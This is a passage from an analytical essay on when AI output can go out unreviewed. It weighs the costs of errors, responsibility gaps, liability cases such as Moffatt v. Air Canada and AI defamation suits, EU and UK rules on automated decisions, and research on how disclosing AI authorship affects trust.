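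But this defence assumes that everyone faces roughly the same risk. Suppose sellers on a marketplace have the uneven rates from before, 0.5% for most and 5.5% for a tenth of them. A wrongful removal costs a seller $20, and a review that prevented all of them would add 40 cents to the fee for each listing. Without review, the results per listing are:

| | Expected loss from removals | Fee saved | Net result |
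|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine-tenths of sellers | $0.10 | $0.40 | gain of $0.30 |
| The other tenth | $1.10 | $0.40 | loss of $0.70 |
| Average | $0.20 | $0.40 | gain of $0.20 |

On the aggregative view, dropping the review is still the better choice. The smaller group can reasonably object, even before anything has gone wrong, because the arrangement makes its members worse off on average so that others can pay less. About eight cents per listing from the other sellers' saving would cover the smaller group's loss. A marketplace that keeps the saving and pays no compensation can't defend itself by pointing out that compensation was possible.

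Comparisons with driving also leave out the precautions. Society tolerates delivery vans that have brakes and insured drivers, but would not tolerate a company that removed the brakes to save money. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel similarly uses Scanlon's theory to argue that people excluded by a shared system can reasonably reject it if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion instead of shifting it to others.

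The two theories agree about a badly written product blurb, since nobody suffers enough to have a serious complaint. They may also agree about the shared marketplace filter, because ten rejections can ruin a seller and a utilitarian counts that harm too. They disagree most when a rare error ruins someone and preventing it would cost a great many people a little money each.

### Unequal people, missing services and repaired mistakes

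Defenders of unreviewed use point out that human decisions are unequal too. Adding a person can add racial bias, as it did with the American judges in Green's survey. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, a small 2026 pilot on speech affected by stroke, found that Whisper recognized one patient's speech better than most untrained listeners did, but did worse than every listener on another patient's sentences. The listeners were not native English speakers, which probably made Whisper look better than it was.

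It makes sense to compare a model with the people it would replace, but the comparison has to cover each group separately, because a model that lowers the average error rate can still raise it for people who stutter. Human bias also varies from firm to firm. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant whom one of those firms turns away has a better chance at other firms, unless they all start using the same model.

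Another defence of unreviewed use is that some people would otherwise get no service, but this is convincing only when those same people bear the errors. A man with aphasia who wants captions for his own family videos may have no human transcriber, and he can delete a sentence he never said. When an employer automatically transcribes and scores a job interview, the candidate bears the errors and may never see the transcript, even though the employer could have listened to the recording.

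Compensation could remove the externality. If the shop repaid every loss in full, *s* would be 1, and the shop would keep the review to save money. But if it repaid only customers who complained, and they accounted for 35% of the harm, it would still drop the review, which pays for itself only at 38%. The shop could reach more customers by using its audit samples to find the kinds of message that tend to be wrong, then searching old messages for them and repaying those affected without waiting for complaints. Money can't fully repair some losses, such as a false accusation that leads to an account ban.

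A quick appeal reduces the harm from each error, but it gives the victim work to do. Sellers in the smaller group would have to appeal eleven times as often as the others. Someone whose speech the software misunderstands may find it especially hard to appeal through another voice system. A seller rejected by ten marketplaces that share a model may need to win ten appeals, unless the model's supplier corrects the mistake for all of them.

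## Who answers for the errors, in ethics and in law

A customer who wants a mistake put right has to find someone responsible for it. This is difficult with unreviewed output, because no person wrote the harmful text or checked it before the customer read it. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a system does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Courts have had less trouble finding someone to hold liable, at least when the victim kept a copy of the output and lost enough to make a claim worthwhile.

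### One wrong message and the people behind it

Suppose the shop's bot tells a customer she can't return a faulty lamp because she bought it in a sale. The shop's policy allows the return, but she believes the bot and throws the lamp away, losing $60. A developer trained the model, and the shop let it answer customers without human review. A contractor wrote the prompt, which told the model to be firm about sale items. The customer could have looked up the policy herself.

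In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote, so its maker and its operator may both lack that control. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and pointless to blame the machine. Most chatbots don't learn from each conversation as Matthias's machines did, but his argument still seems to apply to the case of the lamp, because the developer has never heard of the shop's returns policy and nobody at the shop saw the message.

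Helen Nissenbaum had already described a more ordinary problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do, and the lamp runs into all of them:

- Many hands contributed. The instruction to be firm might have been harmless with another model, and the model might have been harmless with another prompt, so the contractor and the developer can blame each other.
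- People treat bugs as inevitable and therefore as nobody's fault. "Models hallucinate" now serves the same purpose.
- The computer is a convenient scapegoat, as when a shop assistant says that the system made a mistake.
- Companies claim ownership of software but disclaim liability for it. The developer's terms may promise nothing about accuracy, and the shop may print a similar warning under the chat window.

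Matthias thought that sometimes nobody is responsible, whereas Nissenbaum worried that responsible people escape accountability. The lamp case seems closer to Nissenbaum's concern, because several people could easily have prevented the error and each has an excuse.

Companies can also blame somebody who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. If the shop made one clerk approve 600 messages in an eight-hour day, she would have 48 seconds for each. She would miss some errors, as reviewers often do, and the log would show that she had approved them.

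Researchers have done little to settle what would make the job of answering for a model's errors fair. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that the literature calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule it.

When no one reviews a model's output, there is at least no clerk to blame for missing its errors. But a deployer can still shift the blame to the customer by telling her to double-check everything and then pointing out that she didn't.

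Bender objects that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. In her view, accountability makes someone responsible for the truth of a statement and also helps settle what it means. If a clerk writes "you can return this until Friday", the customer knows who made the commitment and can ask whether Friday is included. A bot can produce the same sentence without anyone having made a commitment. The shop could solve much of this problem by treating the bot's statements as its own promises.

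### Choosing not to check

Some philosophers deny that the gap exists. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility covers several practices, including attributing an act to someone, asking them for reasons and holding them to account, and that these are flexible enough to apply to new technology. Perhaps nobody at the shop showed bad character over the lamp, but the shop can still explain why it let a bot decide refunds, and it can pay the $60.

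A simpler reply is that somebody decided to send the messages unreviewed. The shop's manager couldn't foresee this particular message, but if she knew that 3% of refund messages were wrong, she could foresee about 30 wrong messages in every 1,000. She is responsible for accepting that error rate, or for not measuring it. This answers Matthias well because she controlled the policy, even though she didn't control the wording of the message.

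The reply doesn't clear the developer completely. If the developer changes the model overnight and the error rate rises from 3% to 10%, the manager hasn't accepted the higher rate.

Others think some organisations have no right to make this choice. In *Ethical Applications of AI to Public Sector Problems*, Kaplan-Moss distinguishes assistive AI, which gives information to a person who then acts, from automated AI, which acts by itself. He thinks companies can decide that a certain failure rate is acceptable, but governments should not use fully automated AI, because citizens expect fairness from government and its failures can be fatal.

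The programmer Simon Willison drew the line differently when he discussed this essay. He wants a human to own any decision that involves moral ambiguity, so that there is a chance of empathy and somebody is accountable (Willison, 2024). He admitted the irony of writing this in a driverless taxi, which was making life-or-death decisions many times a second. His line seems better. A public library can send automatic reminders about overdue books without an official reading them, but a person should probably make the decision when a private insurer refuses to pay for an operation.

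Even if everyone agrees that the deployer is responsible, the customer has to discover that the bot was wrong before she can get her $60. She then has to prove what it told her, although the chat window has closed and the bot may answer differently next time. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, deployments routinely lack a named accountable person, a record of how the output was produced, and a set process for correcting errors.

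### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes a customer who had a record of a chatbot's reply. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that a customer who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An employee said by phone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could apply later.

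Moffatt applied on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline claimed to have offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The dispute then went to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

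Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it because a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

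Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed by. In February 2024 he awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02.

The damages should apparently have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two $10 addition errors that both favoured the airline. It gives the total for the two tickets as $1,630.36, but they add up to $1,640.36. It gives the reduced price of the first flight as $474.23, but the items listed add up to $464.23.

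The case, famous for the argument about the chatbot, settles less than people often suppose. The law professor Steve Hedley, introducing it to an academic mailing list, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them, so a company that supplied its terms might do better. Nobody showed what kind of chatbot it was, and it may not have been a language model, since the chat took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

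Rivers also didn't hear how often the bot was right, so his decision doesn't establish how accurate an unreviewed bot must be before its deployer has taken reasonable care. American negligence law has a well-known test for reasonable care, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For a human check, this is the same comparison as *c* < *pdL*. A deployer that compares costs honestly and counts everybody's losses should usually pass the test.

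Under a negligence rule, the deployer owes nothing for errors that cost too much to prevent. A shop isn't negligent if it skips checking its product blurbs, for example, because a check costs far more than the harm it prevents. A customer who loses 50 cents because of a bad blurb bears the loss. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, the shop would pay her. It would still skip the check, since its liability would average only 1.5 cents per blurb, less than a check costs. The deployer can therefore owe compensation even for errors that are tolerable in the sense that they cost too much to prevent.

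Air Canada's idea of a legally separate machine may also return in another form. In July 2026, Delaware officials presented a plan for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). If a shop could run its bot through such a firm, a customer might have to claim against a company with no staff and very little money.

### Claims too small to bring

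Moffatt risked $125 in fees to claim $880, so the claim was worth making if it had more than about a 12% chance of success, leaving aside the time it took. Somebody who lost $20 and paid the same fees would need a chance above

$$\frac{125}{125 + 20} \approx 86\%$$

The time matters too. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision about a fare reduction that the airline's own bot had offered.

If a company's bot costs 10,000 customers $20 each, and ten of them go to a tribunal and win, the company pays $200 in damages and $1,250 in fees. That is less than 1% of the $200,000 its customers lost, far below the 38% at which the shop had a reason to check its refund messages. A legal rule may therefore hardly affect what a deployer does, even if every victim could win under it.

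### False answers about people and companies

Moffatt knew what the bot had said, but people whom an AI answer describes falsely may hear about it only when a customer or neighbour asks whether it is true. They can sue for defamation, which broadly means publishing a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a law blog, counts nine such suits over AI output in American courts by June 2026. The two newest concern summaries that allegedly exaggerated accusations in real documents, which people often accuse newspapers of doing too. Section 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why it doesn't protect AI-generated content.

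Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has one of the stronger cases. Customers cancelled after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although the attorney general had never sued it. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the company's executives tried and failed to correct the falsehoods with Google's tools. According to the complaint, Google's AI Overview cited several sources, none of which contained the accusation.

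One Wolf River customer ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 despite the chief executive's assurances. Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and later its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not address whether Google was liable.

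In American law, a public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, and when nobody reviews the output, there may be no such people. The responsibility gap that philosophers describe then becomes a problem of proof, and a company that never looks at its output may find it easier to deny knowing that anything was wrong.

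In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial in a defamation case over false statements ChatGPT had produced about a man named Walters. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains that OpenAI won partly because the user knew ChatGPT might make things up. Walters also had no evidence that anybody at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false.

A plaintiff can try to close the gap by telling the company about the errors. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained publicly about Google's chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024, and sent Google two letters in the summer of 2025. He alleges that its AI then produced 22 more false statements about him, including accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, pointing to its warnings about accuracy. The judge refused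 in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She noted that the Georgia court had examined OpenAI's warnings after both sides had exchanged evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown which warnings Google's users saw.

At this stage the court had to accept anything that was reasonably conceivable, so its ruling was not a finding that Google had defamed Starbuck. For now, it accepted the chatbot's statements that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him and that its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Starbuck will eventually need better evidence for both claims, because a model that invents criminal records is not a reliable source for either.

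Munich's regional court went further on 28 May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop making most of the claims that a Munich publisher and a related company had disputed, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). In January, a search for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" had produced an AI Overview that linked the publisher to subscription traps. The two companies said that Google's AI had mixed them up with unrelated firms.

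According to Vetrugno's *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (2026), German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly liable for other people's pages. Google argued that it therefore had to act only after being notified of an obvious violation, but the Munich court held it directly liable for the overviews. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that the overviews use their own words, that they can contain claims found in no source, and that the old rule would leave victims without a remedy. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The ruling was not final, since Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google planned to appeal.

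Direct liability helps because complaining to Google was slow. The publisher's lawyers wrote on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still gave a similar answer, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the ruling, the overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the companies, but the court still ordered Google not to repeat the claims. The order doesn't compensate the publisher for any customers it lost.

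These courts disagree about how far a warning protects a company. The Georgia user had been warned, whereas the Munich court found nothing in the overview to indicate that its content was unreliable. A general warning may work better for a chatbot whose user knows it makes things up than for an answer at the top of a search page.

### Decisions that a machine may not make alone

Other rules apply before anything has gone wrong, and they usually depend on how serious the decision is. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Companies can still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Companies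 that rely on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company may try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal human. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to an employer that rejects candidates whom a supplier's model scores badly.

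Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a clerk's approval probably wouldn't count as involvement if he approves every recommendation automatically.

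In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad bill on automated decisions at work. The state's 2026 measure against firing workers by AI alone addresses one serious harm, losing a job, so it wouldn't help someone whom scheduling software sent to the wrong branch.

None of these rules would help the customer with the lamp, because losing $60 is unlikely to count as a significant effect. That limit is reasonable if the aim is to put human attention where it does the most good. But the rules apply to each decision separately, so a million small losses don't trigger them, even if together they do more harm than many refused loans.

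### The EU's exceptions for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act also depends on seriousness, but it classifies systems by what they are for. It treats uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit as high-risk. Article 6(3) then exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing a decision. The exemption covers four kinds of task, and in hiring they might look like this:

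| Exempt task | Possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting applications into folders by job |
| Improving work that a person has already finished | Polishing a letter that a manager wrote |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment | Flagging for human review that a recruiter's scores have changed |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating application letters before somebody reads them |

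These exceptions don't apply to a system that profiles people (evaluates them automatically from their personal data). The supplier itself classifies the system and has to document its reasons.

This is the closest the law comes to listing tasks suitable for unreviewed use, but it barely covers errors. If a model translates "I managed the budget" as "I missed the budget", the candidate may lose the interview even though a person reads every letter. The supplier ought to consider such cases when assessing whether its system materially influences decisions, but it may overlook them because translation looks like mere preparation.

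Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses part of Elish's worry, although an employer could still give a well-trained overseer too many cases. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to read every output, since the degree of oversight depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

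These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but that July a package of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 50 covers more everyday uses because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Suppliers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose that a model generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

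That exception lets publishers choose between review and a label. A town council that posts unreviewed machine-written advice about a flood would have to label it, but a shop's lamp descriptions probably wouldn't count as a matter of public interest. A label doesn't give readers the error rate or compensate anybody who acts on a mistake. Victims can't get compensation under the AI Act either. The Munich court noted that the Act only let the publisher complain to a regulator, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

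### Liability without proof of carelessness

The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. These provisions would help people who can't inspect a model.

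But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for their work. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, its developer may have to pay for restoring them. But a customer can't use the directive to recover a refund that a bot talked her out of, because her loss is purely financial. The directive also excludes damage to reputation. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so lawyers may argue about whether a model that gives dangerous medical advice is defective software or a source of bad information.

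### Rules that reach small errors

Older consumer law does cover some small errors. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for his subscription, so he had to pay for longer than he intended. The EU's Court of Justice held that giving one consumer false information can be an unfair commercial practice, even if the company didn't mean to mislead him and nobody else was affected. By that reasoning, a regulator in the EU could act on the message about the lamp, but someone would have to report it first, and few people report a loss of $60.

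Under the Digital Services Act, platforms other than small companies must give users at least six months to complain about a removed post, free of charge, and may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. A person whose holiday photograph is removed can therefore get a person to look at the complaint without showing any significant harm. But users can only use this right if they know about the error. Platforms must notify users when they remove a post, while a customer who receives a false answer from a language model gets no such notice.

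Collective claims could make small losses worth pursuing. EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of its own rules. Separate claims are impractical for the 10,000 customers who each lost $20 because of the bot, but a single case for $200,000 would be practical. The organisation would need records showing who received the wrong message. Shops may not know the messages were wrong, because they generally have no duty to audit a random sample of their bots' refusals.

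## Objections that remain when the output is correct

Some critics would object to the shop's bot even if it never made a mistake, so that no customer lost a refund she was owed and nobody had a reason to sue. Customers may believe that a person wrote to them, some messages seem to deserve a person's attention, and the clerks who used to write the replies may have lost their jobs.

The cost formula shows why a better model doesn't answer these objections. Suppose a recipient loses something worth *v* simply because no person was involved. The average cost of an unreviewed output is then

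$$pL + v$$

and a lower error rate reduces only the first term. For a message that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, *v* is about zero. For a letter of condolence, it may be nearly the whole cost. Review doesn't necessarily remove it either, since a clerk who proofreads a generated condolence letter still hasn't written one.

Some critics would not accept *v* as a measure of the wrong. Someone deceived about who wrote to her can object that the deception was wrong even if she never noticed any loss.

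### Messages that seem to come from a person

Koko is an online service where people give one another emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3 to support about 4,000 people. According to Gizmodo, users could ask "Koko Bot" to draft a reply, which they could then edit, send or reject. They sent about 30,000 messages this way. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes Morris's claim that these messages were rated significantly higher than human ones. Koko nevertheless ended the trial after a few days because, he said, it "felt kind of sterile".

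Many people who read the announcement thought Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them. According to Gizmodo Australia, Morris replied that Koko had explained the bot when users joined, and that each message carried the notice "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". If so, recipients knew more than the critics assumed, but they couldn't tell from the notice whether the other person had rewritten the draft or just sent it. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that Morris also considered specific consent unnecessary because users had signed the standard agreement. This is a weak defence, since few people looking for help will have read the terms of service closely.

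A month later, on 16 February 2023, a diversity office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students and staff about a shooting at Michigan State University that had killed three students. The email called the shooting a "tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other". According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), small print at the bottom described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT and cited it as a "personal communication", a label scholars normally use for letters and conversations.

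The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) broke the story, and an associate dean apologised the next day. Two deans then stepped back from their duties (Castillo, 2023, *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting*).

Koko's users approved each message, and three people signed the Vanderbilt email and had presumably read it, so neither case was strictly unreviewed use. The complaints weren't about factual errors either. The cases are more useful here because people objected even though somebody had checked the text and disclosed the use of AI in some form.

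A message can be accurate and still mislead the reader about where it came from. A condolence letter is evidence that the sender stopped to think about the recipient, partly because writing one takes effort. If a model produced it in two seconds, she may draw a false conclusion even though every sentence is true. A writer doesn't have to disclose a spelling checker, because knowing about it wouldn't change what the reader concludes. A reasonable test for disclosure is whether the recipient would take the message differently if she knew how the sender had produced it.

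Defenders of generated condolences can point out that people have long sent printed cards with verses by strangers, and that politicians read speeches written by their staff. These practices don't deceive anyone who knows about them, and generated condolences might not either if everyone came to expect them. But readers would then also doubt the letters that people had written themselves, and those writers would lose credit for their effort.

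### What happens when people are told

There is experimental evidence that labeling a message as written by a person or by an AI is enough to change how people receive it. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. A model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs.

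Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes one of these studies in detail. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and then rated the reply. On average, those who thought a person had written it rated it more empathic than those who thought an AI had, by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.34). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

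Zhao, a doctoral student, repeated the study for a class with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47 among 272 people. On a separate 100-point measure of warmth, energy and trust, replies averaged 77.6 with the human label and 69.7 with the AI label. The labels had less effect on whether people felt understood than on whether they felt that the other party shared their feelings and cared. That makes sense, because a reply written by an AI can show understanding but can't show that somebody cares.

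In Rubin and colleagues' studies, people who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply also found it less empathic and supportive. That supports the worry about people who still write their own letters. Zhao's smaller study found no clear effect of such suspicions.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a research review, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate the same text lower if they think it came from AI. They still prefer human empathy, sometimes even if they have to wait for it. Koko's high ratings are therefore compatible with the criticism it received.

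Disclosure also affects trust in whoever used the model. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell if the person said AI had only proofread the work or a human had checked it. These percentages can't be compared directly with the *d* values, because they don't show how much people's ratings varied.

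Trust fell even further when somebody else revealed the AI use, but this may not be enough of an incentive to disclose. Suppose the professor's trust score is 100 if nobody knows, 84 if he discloses and 70 (an invented figure) if someone exposes him. If *q* is the chance of exposure, his expected score from keeping quiet is 100 − 30*q*, which is above 84 when *q* is below about 53%. In that case, a professor who cares only about being trusted will keep quiet. This is a good argument for a general duty to disclose, because otherwise the honest professor is at a disadvantage.

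In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine a human resources manager telling them that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and they tended to describe it as unusual, insincere, or a way of avoiding her work. ChatGPT scored the answers for these themes, and the researchers checked its scores without coding the answers independently, so the exact pattern deserves some caution. A separate experiment supported the researchers' account that people first see the use of AI as unusual, then doubt the person's commitment and sincerity, and finally trust them less.

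If that account is right, the penalty should shrink as using AI for work becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann think this may happen. The penalty seems more likely to shrink for shortlists than for condolences, where the objection is that the sender made no effort, which still applies when using AI is common.

The kind of notice may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that not every disclosure reduced trust, though readers' wish for transparency could conflict with their trust in AI-assisted news. A publisher must then find a notice that tells readers what they want to know. The shop's task is easier because one line at the top of the chat can tell customers they are talking to a bot. European law already requires something similar.

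A fall in trust is not a good reason to hide the use of AI. If recipients value a message less once they know how it was written, the information matters to them, and a sender who withholds it benefits from their false belief.

### When a person should pay attention

Disclosure wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a person should have done the writing or made the decision. Gregory Kaebnick argues for this view in The Hastings Center's *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?*, an essay about a Swiss church where visitors could put questions to a holographic Jesus powered by ChatGPT. He finds the usual complaints about errors inadequate because future models may correct those errors. A friend who was writing a biography told him he "would rather die" than let an AI write it.

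A group of journal editors that includes Kaebnick discussed whether language models could write, review or edit for them. They concluded that their main purpose was to bring people into a conversation about ethics, which good articles alone would not do. In such work, Kaebnick argues, human involvement is itself the main good, as well as a way to catch mistakes. He makes a similar argument about morality, which he thinks people must work out and endorse together. But he accepts that AI could largely take over mostly technical roles, such as reading X-rays or writing code, if it became reliable.

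If an activity's value comes from taking part, that is a good argument for keeping people in it, but it doesn't show that every recipient is owed a person's attention. Editors who write articles together would lose their community if models wrote all the articles, but a customer who wants a delivery date isn't trying to join a community.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers whether people should have a general right to have a human make government decisions about them, and concludes that they should not. One argument for such a right is that letting people take part in decisions about them respects their dignity. Huq replies that an official may judge people quickly, dislike them or make them discuss their failings with a powerful stranger, so an impersonal machine may protect their dignity better. He also suspects that the wish for human contact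 is partly a habit that the next generation won't share, and calls it perhaps "little more than an aesthetic preference".

Another argument is that only a person can hear reasons the system's designers didn't anticipate. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was wrongly flagged by an automated background check and denied housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into the result. He accepts that the official helped her, but doubts that a general right to human review would reduce errors overall. People with weak cases would appeal too, and wealth and education might be better predictors of who appealed than the merits of the case. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets proper standards of accuracy and fairness.

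In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to arguments that start from how badly people decide. They think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. Huq concedes part of this, since he thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. He was also writing about systems that predict outcomes from past data, before language models could hold a conversation.

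His conclusion also leaves open that a shop can have a good reason to provide a person even if its customers have no right to one. Suppose a shop allows returns within 30 days, and a customer writes on day 31 because she has been in hospital. The bot correctly refuses. A clerk might have made an exception. Huq argues that mercy can't be the basis of a right, because nobody is entitled to it, but the customer is still worse off if nobody can grant it. The shop could add illness to the policy, but it can't list every good excuse in advance.

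### A parcel, a rejected post and an injury

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms that a right to a human decision could take. People could appeal a machine's decision to a human reviewer, opt out of machine decisions in advance, or have machines excluded from certain decisions altogether.

A customer who asks where her parcel is wants a fact, and if a bot gives her the right answer, a clerk could add little and might take longer. The objection that she is owed human attention hardly applies, unless the parcel contains something like her father's ashes and she is plainly upset.

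The case for having a person consider a rejected post is less clear. Most people whose advertisement exceeds a word limit only need to be told that it does. But if a platform removes a satirical post as abuse, the author may want to explain what she meant, and the decision may involve a moral judgement about what counts as abuse. A right to contest the decision suits this case well, because a person reviews it only if the author asks. Requiring a person to consider every post before removal would take up reviewers' time with spam.

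The claim that a person should read a customer's message is strongest when she writes that a heater she bought from the shop burned her child. A chatbot might correctly tell her to stop using it and how to get a refund. It could also produce a well-written apology, but nobody at the shop would have learned about the injury, felt sorry or promised to do anything. She can reasonably expect someone to read her message and answer for the company.

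Providing that person need not cost much. If one in 1,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly requests is about an injury, and each of those takes 20 minutes to handle, the work comes to about 33 hours a month. The model could still sort the messages, as long as it sent doubtful ones to staff.

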